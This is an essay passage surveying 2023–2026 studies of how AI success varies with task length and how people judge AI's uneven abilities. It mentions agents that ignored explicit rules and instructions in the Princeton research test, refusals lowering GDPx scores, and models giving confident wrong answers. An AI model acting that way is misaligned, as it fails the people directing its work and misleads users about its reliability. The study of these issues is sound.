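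The tasks come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 picked out the 62.6% of the database's 18,786 tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote short, realistic examples of these tasks, called instances, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote answers. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation each rated five answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits, an 8 that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better. The final data cover 6,648 tasks, 12,078 instances and more than 60,000 ratings.

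Mertens and colleagues fitted this equation to the ratings:

P(success) = σ(α + β · log₁₀ T)

T is the number of minutes a person needs for the task, and σ is the S-shaped function from the ECI. α sets the general level of success, and the slope β is how much the sum in brackets changes when a task gets ten times longer. For answers that needed no edits, α was 1.02 and β was −0.27. Models produced such answers 60% of the time. From that rate, a task ten times longer has a success rate about 6.6 percentage points lower.

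The slope in METR's data is −1.08, four times as steep. The table's first three columns of percentages come from the MIT study's fitted curves. The last column starts from the same success rate on one-hour tasks but uses METR's slope.

| Time a person needs | No edits needed | At least average quality | Better than average | No edits needed, with METR's slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 69% | 59% | 34% | 83% |
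| 1 hour | 63% | 53% | 29% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 46% | 25% | 37% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 40% | 21% | 17% |

On the MIT curve, the success rate would fall from 80% to 50% only if tasks became more than 100,000 times longer. On METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell by the same amount when tasks became 11 times longer.

Newer models also improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. The slope was almost the same for the best models of 2023–2024 (−0.27) and the best of 2025 (−0.28), but the newer curve was higher. Large models, by contrast, beat small ones mainly on short tasks. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Because the curve was flat and rose almost evenly, Mertens and colleagues concluded that AI progress in this kind of work is a rising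 tide. If the trend continues, they expect success rates of 88–97% by 2030 at the lowest acceptable quality. They treat this as an upper bound, since growth in computing power may slow.

The flat curve also produces a misleading statistic. The length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months in the MIT data, which looks faster than METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. But on such a flat curve, that length doubles when the success rate rises by only about two percentage points, compared with about eight on METR's curve. Mertens and colleagues recognise this problem and prefer to measure progress by the success rate, which rose by 8 to 10 points a year.

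### What a flat slope leaves open

Neither estimation errors nor METR's shortest tasks easily explain why this slope is flatter than METR's. Workers estimated how long the tasks take, and random errors in those estimates would flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference. METR's data include tasks that take only seconds, but METR's slope is still −0.99 without the shortest ones.

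The format of the tasks is a bigger problem. GPT-5 had to fit each instance, including all the information needed to solve it, into about 150 words, and the models had to answer in 700 words or fewer. A job that takes a person two days therefore reached the models in much the same form as one that takes ten minutes. Mertens and colleagues point out that the limit on answers should hurt long tasks most, which would make the slope steeper. But GPT-5's short descriptions may have left out much of what makes long jobs hard, such as finding the right file or keeping 40 pages consistent. The study also excludes work that requires other software or back-and-forth with people.

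The study included only text tasks that a language model already looked useful for, so it can't show whether AI is progressing on other work in the economy.

A flat slope also doesn't mean that AI is equally capable at all kinds of task. If AI always succeeded at one kind of task and always failed at another, and the two kinds were equally common at every length, the curve would be flat at 50%. In the MIT data, success ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. The repair figure covers written work, not physical repairs. Each figure averages many tasks, which probably hides larger differences between individual ones. Longer tasks were clearly harder for AI in about half of the 22 job families, while the rest showed no clear relationship between length and success.

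A smooth average can consist of many small waves, each a sudden jump on a few tasks. If AI went from always failing to always succeeding at 1% of tasks each month, the overall success rate would climb steadily, but the people who did the newly automated tasks would still face an abrupt change. Moravec's rising water covers one skill after another in this way, whereas the tide in the MIT study is supposed to lift performance on all tasks together. Newer models did improve by similar amounts in most job families, which is decent evidence against sudden jumps across a whole profession. It is weaker evidence about single tasks, because only five of the 41 models answered each instance.

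### Whole projects

Another test from the same period found a much lower success rate. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported in October 2025 that the best AI agent completed only 2.5% of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard. Half of the projects had taken people at least 11.5 hours. For tasks of that length, the MIT curve implies that about 46% of AI answers were at least as good as an average worker's.

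The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* explains that an agent gets the client's brief and all the input files. Human graders then compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The index leaves out projects that require physical work or direct contact with the client, so in those respects it is easier than real freelancing.

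By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had raised the top score to 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Claude Opus 4.8 came second with 8.3%. Graders had assessed 218 of Fable 5's projects when the US government restricted access to the model, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the others. These figures are probably out of date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) announced improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, skills that many of the projects need.

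Some of the failures were easy to miss. Fable 5 designed a better ring than earlier models did, but the ring still looked unprofessional on closer inspection. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model of the building was flawed. When the researchers tried using AI as a judge, it gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high. To catch the flaws in the 3D model, a judge has to open the file in the right software and inspect the geometry, and AI agents are particularly bad at using such software.

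GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, gave results closer to the MIT study's. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* reported the first scores in September 2025. Claude Opus 4.1's win rate against industry experts was 47.6%, and GPT-4o's was 12.4%. In the MIT study, 49.7% of answers were of at least average quality. The match is partly luck, since the MIT figure averages 41 models, including some weak ones. But most tasks in both tests require a piece of writing or a document that AI can produce in one go, while the Remote Labor Index requires a finished project, often with several files.

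OpenAI now has a second version, GDPval v2, with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, and that GPT-6.2 Sol improved on its predecessor by 5.3 points. These gains show steady progress over a couple of months, but not how close the models are to the professionals.

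### Partial credit and finished jobs

Results from tests in October and November 2026 differ as much as those from 2025. Much of the difference seems to come from how the tests score work that is mostly right.

| Test | Work | Scoring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional assignments with several steps | Partial credit | 78% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Epoch AI's own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research | Average score against a list of criteria | 65% (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) |
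| Harvey LAB-AA | Legal assignments based on several documents | The work must meet every requirement | 15% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| GDPx | Long tasks in 11 fields | Share of tasks completed | 12% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The figures for Agents' Last Exam and Harvey LAB-AA come from Tabletowo's *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami*, a Polish news report. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the test on Epoch AI's own work. In an earlier attempt by Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, AI failed every task. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), from a Turkish technology site, reports on GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis created as a more realistic alternative to GDPval. In GDPx's finance tasks, an agent has to find the information it needs among thousands of files.

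Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of meeting each of an assignment's 20 requirements. Its average partial credit is 90%, but if the failures are independent, it meets all 20 only 12% of the time. If a new model raises the chance to 97%, partial credit rises by seven points, while the share of perfect assignments rises to 54%. The same improvement would look gradual on a test that gives partial credit and sudden on one that counts only perfect assignments. In practice the second increase would probably be smaller, because failures tend to cluster in the hardest projects. Even so, a forecaster who sees a score of 16% on the Remote Labor Index shouldn't assume that 50% is many years away.

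Legal work shows the effect of test design most clearly. In the MIT study, models released by August 2025 gave acceptable answers to about half of the legal tasks. On Harvey LAB-AA, the much stronger Claude Fable 5.2 passed 7.2%, and GPT-6.2 Astra passed 15%. Every model scored zero on the law tasks in GDPx. Harvey LAB-AA is harder than the MIT test because models have to find the facts in several documents instead of getting them all in one short prompt, and because a single invented citation reduces the score on an assignment to zero. A lawyer who wants a first draft to edit may care more about the MIT result, but a client who wants to do without a lawyer should care more about the other two.

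The low GDPx scores partly reflect refusals. SemiAnalysis thinks safety filters lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6 Astra ranks first when the three affected fields are excluded. Fourteen start-ups wrote the tasks. They sell training data to AI companies, so they have some interest in showing that models still need more training, though that doesn't make the tasks unrealistic.

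### Tasks that researchers choose to delegate

All of these tests use tasks fixed in advance. In its November 2026 report on research acceleration, OpenAI instead estimated how often agents finished, without human help, the tasks that its researchers actually gave them. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

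The two increases are almost equal, 23 and 22 points, which resembles the parallel rise in the MIT study. But success falls much faster with task length in OpenAI's figures. Tasks in the longer band are roughly twice as long as those in the shorter one, and in October their success rate was 11 points lower. On the MIT curve, doubling the length would lower the rate by about two points. Mertens and colleagues suggest that their slope differs from METR's mainly because the work differs, and OpenAI's figures support that. An agent doing AI research usually has to run code and build on the results, as in METR's tasks, so an early mistake can ruin all the later work.

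OpenAI's figures don't isolate improvements in the models. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated. Agents had an estimated success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing inference code, which runs finished models. If researchers delegated these two tasks equally often, the overall rate would be 52%. If three-quarters of the tasks were monitoring, it would be 65.5%, even if the agents hadn't improved. The figures could also understate improvement, because researchers who trust a better agent may give it harder work.

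The success rates for particular tasks, which cover 1 August to 18 October, are better evidence of unevenness. Besides the 79% for monitoring, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that agents succeeded 72% of the time at answering technical questions but only 29% at building environments for training and testing models. Broader categories looked more even, because averaging hides much of the variation between tasks, even within one company's research. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The best and worst individual tasks were 54 points apart, compared with 19 points between whole job families in the MIT study.

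The order of these tasks fits poorly with the theory that AI does best where a program can check the result. Developers can test inference code automatically, at least in part, yet it has the lowest success rate. This may be because the code has to work with a lot of the company's other software, so agents may lack context. Monitoring a training run may also require fewer steps that depend on each other. OpenAI's figures can't confirm either explanation, and differences in task length could account for some of the gap.

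AI can also have a high success rate on delegated tasks while doing a small share of the total work. Anthropic measures that share more directly. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Because Anthropic weights tasks by the time people spend on them and relies partly on ratings by Claude, readers can't tell from its 26% and OpenAI's 46% which company has automated more of its research.

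### Direction, taste and judgment

OpenAI's researchers still choose most of their research directions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes a September report in which OpenAI sorted agents' activity into six phases of research. Agents were doing more in every phase than in January, but researchers rarely used them for high-level planning. In interviews for the November report, researchers criticised the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce important ideas for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

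A team led from Princeton University tested agents on research where they had to find the direction themselves. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes the method, which the team calls a shadow evaluation. The researchers behind two unpublished AI papers wrote down their main research questions, and agents then had six days, thousands of dollars' worth of AI use, and computing power to answer them. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have learned the results in training or found them online. The same researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

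The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly gave up on them because of results from poor or artificial data. They dropped their most ambitious goals within a day and never fundamentally changed course again. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for AI use unspent, although they could see the balance and had instructions to use it. They also ignored explicit rules about how long to explore and how long the paper could be.

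The agents' own reviews had raised many of the objections that the experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of looking for a better approach. The co-authors, who include Toner, disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or were unable to let go of an early conclusion.

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The team's leaders are well-known sceptics of explosive AI progress, so they recruited some collaborators who disagree with them. A commenter on the post added that the study tested OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, as well as the models. Software that kept better track of time and money might fix some failures without any change to the model, but the rejected directions look harder to fix this way.

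In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) described several trials of a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, and found a milder version of the problem. He defined AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer, and judged that Fable 5.2 almost met this definition. He called it "Jagged AGI" because it still did much worse than people at parts of many tasks. His definition excludes physical work and dealing with other people, and therefore most complete jobs.

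In one trial, he asked Fable to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. As far as he could tell, nobody had published instructions for this. Fable studied the keyboard's software to learn how its lights and knob worked, then produced six playable games on its first try.

Mollick also told Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and need at most 20 minutes of his time each month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter-like service that would tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced this work by the end of a semester. But he stopped the trial before launch, partly because he worried that the business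 would take customers' money without giving them enough in return. Because the business never launched, the trial is good evidence that Fable can plan a business but weak evidence that it can run one.

The clearest gaps appeared when Mollick asked Fable to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable researched all 35 major works on the reading list, built a website, and had other agents check the facts. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests. After he complained, Fable made a childish game about ringing bells. It also wrote confident explanations of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes after Mollick pointed it out, but it hadn't noticed any of them by itself.

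Mollick wasn't sure whether these faults came from the AI's poor taste or from his instructions. His trials can't show which, since he picked the tasks, judged the results alone, and gave no human expert the same vague requests. A web designer might also have needed a few attempts to guess what he wanted. Still, these faults are very different from miscounting letters, as models did in 2024. They concern what makes work good, which is hard to write down as a list of requirements and therefore hard to train for.

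Fable hadn't noticed its own problems but could fix them quickly, while the agents in the Princeton study had noticed many of theirs and still couldn't fix them. Mollick commented on each version of Fable's work, but the original authors saw the agents' papers only at the end. A useful follow-up would let the authors give the agents a few sentences of feedback each day. If the papers became publishable, a human expert could supply the missing ability in minutes a day. Otherwise, the agents would need more than feedback from someone with good taste.

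## Experiments on how people judge what AI can do

People can make up for an AI's weaknesses only if they know roughly where those weaknesses are. Every technology is good at some things and bad at others, but "with AI, we don't know which is which", as the economist Joshua Gans put it in *How can we tell good AI from bad?* (The Straits Times). Since 2023, several teams have run experiments on how people judge what AI can do. Many participants seem to have treated AI as a rather clever person who finds the same things easy or hard as other people do.

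### Consultants with GPT-4

The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from an experiment with 758 junior consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave one group no AI, a second GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, and a third GPT-4 plus a short training in writing prompts. The consultants' bonuses depended partly on how well they did. The final version of the paper appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026.

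About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe, in 18 steps ranging from market analysis to an inspirational memo for employees. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had checked beforehand that GPT-4 was good at these steps. The others had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most growth potential. The spreadsheet they received looked complete, but some interview notes contained details that changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to miss those details if a consultant simply pasted in the instructions and files.

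| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: average quality out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: steps completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: minutes to reach the last step | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand: correct recommendations | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand: coherence of the advice out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The consultants knew this kind of work well and were free to ignore GPT-4, yet those who had it gave worse advice about the brands. A manager might not have noticed, because graders who didn't know the right answer rated advice written with AI as more coherent, even when it was wrong. Training in prompting didn't help consultants catch the error and may have made them less careful, although the difference between the trained and untrained AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

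Dell'Acqua and colleagues concluded that skilled workers can't easily see where the frontier lies. That is plausible, but the results don't include the consultants' predictions of how GPT-4 would do on each task. The consultants relied on GPT-4 too much, perhaps because they misjudged it or were glad to finish early. The experiment also had only one task outside the frontier, which the researchers designed to be hard for GPT-4, so it can't show how often consultants run into such tasks. The models of late 2026 may well handle this one.

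### What people infer from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked participants to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 of these judgments, on questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic. Vafa and colleagues call the way people revise their estimates the "human generalization function".

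For most random pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates. To study the exceptions, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict when people would change their minds, which it did fairly well. It predicted that a correct answer about a television sitcom wouldn't affect people's expectations about arithmetic, but that a wrong answer in chemistry would make them doubt an answer about metabolism. Wrong answers generally had more influence than right ones. For example, people's expectations about a complex chemistry question would probably stay the same if an AI got a basic question about colour right, but were more likely to change if it got the colour question wrong.

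Inferences like these can make a better model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Because students learn single-variable calculus before multivariable, someone who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all three subjects. If they give it ten questions in each, it gets 20 out of 30 right. The first model, which they use only for arithmetic, gets every question right.

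Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well people's predicted expectations matched its answers, and gave overconfidence more weight when mistakes would do serious harm. For users who would rely on a model when they were at least 50% sure of it, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, and a small model called Alpaca had the worst, 0.466. For users who needed to be 99% sure, GPT-4 came last with 0.379 and Alpaca came first with 0.392.

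That difference is very small. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model's wrong answers, and they were a little over 60% confident in those answers for both models. The difference may also exist simply because GPT-4 gave more right answers. The survey didn't name any models, so people could judge a model only by the answer they saw, and a right answer would have raised their confidence in its other answers, including the wrong ones. A strong model can therefore surprise people even if its mistakes follow no strange pattern.

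### Human difficulty as a guide to AI

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people assume a task is hard for AI if it is hard for humans. They took 414 multiple-choice questions from international school maths tests and measured each question's difficulty by the percentage of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5, got 82% right and did about as well on the questions people found hardest as on the ones they found easiest.

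They then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and another 222 to predict a random person's. On average, the first group gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of getting the easiest questions right and a 65% chance on the hardest, overestimating it on easy questions and underestimating it on hard ones. The second group gave a random person 85% and 30%. The predictions for ChatGPT closely resembled those that the most optimistic tenth of the second group made about people, as if ChatGPT were someone who was good at maths.

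Difficulty also affected how much people learned from a single answer. By Dreyfuss and Raux's estimates, seeing ChatGPT get a very hard question right raised people's expectations about 13 percentage points more than seeing it get a very easy one right. A mistake on an easy question lowered them about 5 points more than a mistake on a hard one. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found a related error in preregistered studies using easy and hard versions of 12 kinds of task. People overestimated how much AI would help them with the easy versions.

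Dreyfuss and Raux call this habit human projection and describe it with an equation:

perceived difficulty = λ · (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) · (difficulty for AI)

If λ is 0, the person correctly judges how hard each task is for AI. If it is 1, they assume that every task is as hard for AI as it is for people. They also assume that AI has one level of ability, and that its chance of success depends on this level and the difficulty of the task, much as in the equation behind the ECI. They therefore picture tasks arranged along a single line, in order of their difficulty for people. In Mollick's drawing, they would expect the fortress wall to follow the dashed line. The judgments that Vafa and colleagues collected suggest a slightly richer picture, in which people use a separate line for each group of related subjects.

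In 2024, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models often don't fail where people expect them to. Their paper, *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, is separate from the one on the ADeLe scales. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, an outside researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, summarised the finding as larger models doing better on difficult tasks but becoming less reliable on simple ones. Larger models also tended to give plausible but wrong answers instead of declining to answer. The team later published dozens of examples of failures from newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those models are now old too, and the examples don't show how common such failures were.

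Some newer results suggest that human difficulty is a better guide than this. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested AI agents on long computer tasks and sorted the tasks by how long they would take a skilled person. Of the tasks that would take more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for the agents, compared with 57.4% of those between half an hour and two hours and 44.4% of the shorter ones. But many tasks that are quick for people were still hard for the agents. For example, people can easily close a moving pop-up window, but an agent that sees only occasional screenshots can't do it reliably. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave everyday questions about cause and effect to 142 people and 46 models, and found that both made similar errors. METR's results also show AI succeeding less often on tasks that take people longer.

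Someone who knows nothing else about a task is therefore right to start with how hard it would be for a person. But people can rely on this too much, as they did in the maths experiment.

All of these judgments were about what AI could do at the time. A person who ranks tasks for AI by how hard people find them could still believe that AI will master all of them next year, or never. The ranking does suggest that AI will master the tasks people find easy before the ones they find hard, the opposite of what Moravec observed. These experiments didn't test whether people forecast progress that way.

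### Mistakes that no person would make

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested projection outside the laboratory, with a chatbot called Dewey on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey could give only answers that the website's staff had checked, but it sometimes answered a different question from the one asked. When a parent asked which brand of car seat to buy, for instance, one answer explained where in the car to put the seat and another recommended baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person might conceivably make the first mistake.

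The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents three helpful answers from Dewey and then two useless ones, which were fairly reasonable misunderstandings for half the participants and stranger ones for the other half. The strange mistakes lowered people's estimate of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. Participants could then choose a link to Dewey or to a list of parenting articles. Dewey was chosen by 49% of those who had seen the reasonable mistakes and 39% of those who had seen the strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) used Dewey. The difference in choices is good evidence that strange mistakes put people off, but the difference in later use is weaker evidence because so few people used it.

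*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that people's intuitions also go wrong because they expect others to compensate for their weaknesses, as a student who gets a D may do by working harder. One AI model kept proposing invalid chess positions, although it could have written a program to check them with chess software it had already loaded. The paper argues from examples, and later models may not make the same mistake.

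A newer experiment found less evidence that people mind errors on easy tasks more than errors on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 American adults watch an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Participants who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average and those who had seen errors on hard ones bid 25, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

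This doesn't rule out the effect that Dreyfuss and Raux found. Anthis and colleagues planned their sample to detect differences of about five cents, but even two extra errors lowered bids by only two or three cents. A mistake on an easy diagram could have a large effect relative to that without showing up clearly. In a survey before and after the experiment, errors on easy diagrams lowered people's expectations of AI significantly more than other errors did.

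Anthis and colleagues suggest that two things affect whether people rely on an uneven tool: alignment (how well the tool's strengths match what people expect) and clarity (how sure people are about what it can do). A calculator is nothing like a person, but everyone knows what it is for. In the diagram experiment, people could easily see which diagrams the tool got wrong. Parents who saw Dewey confuse car seats with baby food had no such pattern to learn. If this explanation is right, people can cope with a jagged frontier as long as they can tell which tasks the tool does well.

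### Whether experience corrects the picture

The best test of learning in these studies is another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, in which participants assigned each of 60 maths questions to either an AI or a random person and saw the result each time. People got 78% right on the half that were at grade-school level and 23% right on the half that were at high-school level. The AI got 66% right on both halves, so the best plan was to give it only the high-school questions.

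After the 60 rounds, participants made a final choice about who should answer each type of question. Some had worked with an AI called Morgan, which had a humanlike logo and typed out its answers. Of these, 55% chose the best plan and 34% assigned every type to Morgan. Others had used the same AI under the name "black box". Of these, 73% chose the best plan and 15% assigned every type to the AI.

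In theory, someone who projects completely (λ = 1) never settles on dividing the work between AI and people. If they see AI beat people at one type of question, they conclude that it must be better at the other type too. Most participants did divide the work, so either they didn't project completely or they learned from experience. Giving everything to the AI also loses fairly little accuracy here. It gets 66% of the questions right, compared with 72% for the best plan and about 50% for giving everything to people.

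The final choices come from only 117 people. In an earlier round with 309 participants, the black-box version again led fewer people to give AI every task, but it didn't lead more of them to the best plan. That round didn't label the questions as grade-school or high-school level, and many participants misjudged which ones people found hard. Experience may therefore help much more when someone has already sorted the tasks into useful groups. Real work rarely comes sorted, and people often don't find out immediately whether an answer was right. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* also implies that learning where an AI is reliable takes a long time when tasks differ in many ways.

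People may misjudge even their own experience with AI. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) asked people how well they expected to do with a chatbot on tasks such as recreating a picture, and afterwards how well they thought they had done. Their evaluations reflected their expectations more than the chatbot's performance. Someone who judges this way could use AI for months without correcting a false picture of it.

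Developers could also change the AI to suit people's expectations. Raux told Zaino (2025), in *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*, that training might give extra weight to avoiding the mistakes that most damage trust. This would probably stop some people from giving up on useful tools. But if it only replaced strange mistakes with reasonable-looking ones, the remaining errors would be harder to spot. The consultants' wrong but persuasive advice shows why that matters.

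Another option is to show users how reliable the AI is on their current task. Vafa and colleagues suggested interfaces that do this but didn't test one. The easiest way would be to ask the model how likely it is to succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tried this on 1,140 short programming tasks, using models that answered without reasoning first. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most predicted better than chance which tasks they would get right. Estimates like these could help users decide which answers to check first, but the percentages would make people too confident.

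## Experiments on how metaphors and graphs change judgments

People often picture AI before they have seen much of what it can do, and Romero claims that these pictures determine what they predict. A picture could change what people notice (for example, by making them wonder about AI's weakest abilities), what they predict (such as the year in which AI will match doctors), or what they choose (such as a product or a policy). Psychologists have run many experiments on metaphors, but most measured attitudes or choices, and few were about AI.

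### Crime as a beast or a virus

The idea that metaphors guide thought owes most to *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), by the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson. They argued that people understand abstract things through more familiar ones and carry conclusions over from one to the other. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* gives the example of a "refugee flood", which suggests putting up fences because people hold back floods with dams. Someone who pictures AI as rising water may likewise expect it to cover every skill eventually, as water that keeps rising covers every hill. *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?* summarises the strong form of the theory, in which metaphors determine how people think and act. Romero makes much the same claim about AI.

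In the standard test of the theory, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. The statistics were the same in both versions. The students then wrote what Addison should do, and two coders sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police and longer sentences, and reform, such as better schools and less poverty. Four more experiments used participants recruited online.

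| What participants did | Favoured enforcement after "beast" | Favoured enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed a solution; the metaphor ran through several phrases | 74% | 56% |
| Proposed a solution; the metaphor was one word in the first sentence | 71% | 54% |
| Thought of a synonym for the word, then read a report without the metaphor | 64% | 65% |
| Chose an issue to investigate; the metaphor came first | 40% | 22% |
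| Chose an issue to investigate; the metaphor came last | 31% | 36% |

Thinking about beasts or viruses beforehand made no difference, so the effect seems to depend on applying the metaphor to crime. The metaphor also had no effect when it came in the last sentence, from which Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that it works by shaping how people interpret what they read next. In the experiments where the metaphor came first, only 3% to 15% of participants named it as an influence, and most cited the crime statistics.

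The experiments in which people chose an issue to investigate come closest to measuring what readers notice, because participants were deciding what to find out. The other experiments measured which solutions people favoured. No participants had to predict anything, such as how much crime Addison would have the following year, so we would learn little about forecasts even from a perfect replication.

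### Replications and average effects

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found that the metaphor still affected which policies people picked from a list. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, tried to find out what caused the effect. Other phrases in the report, such as "defense systems have weakened", suit both a beast and a virus and could reinforce either metaphor, so the researchers wrote a version without those phrases. They also wrote a neutral version that called crime a "problem". In two of their four experiments, they asked people for their policy preferences before showing them the report.

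The metaphor had no effect in any of the four experiments. The largest had 1,026 participants, each scored from 0 (their two favourite policies were both reforms) to 2 (both were enforcement). The average score was 1.05 after reading "beast", 1.09 after "virus" and 1.10 after "problem". In the experiments that also measured preferences beforehand, people favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever word they saw. In the American one, the average score rose from 0.75 before reading to 1.15 after.

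Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, should be counted as reform rather than enforcement. In 2011, 35 people had rated it 59 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement). In 2014, 242 new raters put it at 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with data from a new one of their own. With neighbourhood watch counted as reform, 34.0% of "beast" readers chose enforcement first, compared with 29.6% of "virus" readers.

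They had a decent reason for the change, but the result depends on it. Under the old classification, the same data seemed to show that "virus" made people keener on enforcement. In a cleaner experiment that left out the disputed policy, 521 people chose between street patrols and education. Of the "beast" readers, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of the "virus" readers. This effect is small (a Cohen's w of 0.09, where 0.1 counts as small) and only just statistically significant. The gap between Republicans and Democrats in the same experiment was 22 points, whereas the 2011 paper had described the metaphor's effect as larger than the difference between the parties.

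The German-language study also found the beast and virus effect, and it made no difference whether participants read that crime *was* a beast or was *like* one. Together, these experiments suggest that the effect exists but is much smaller than it first looked.

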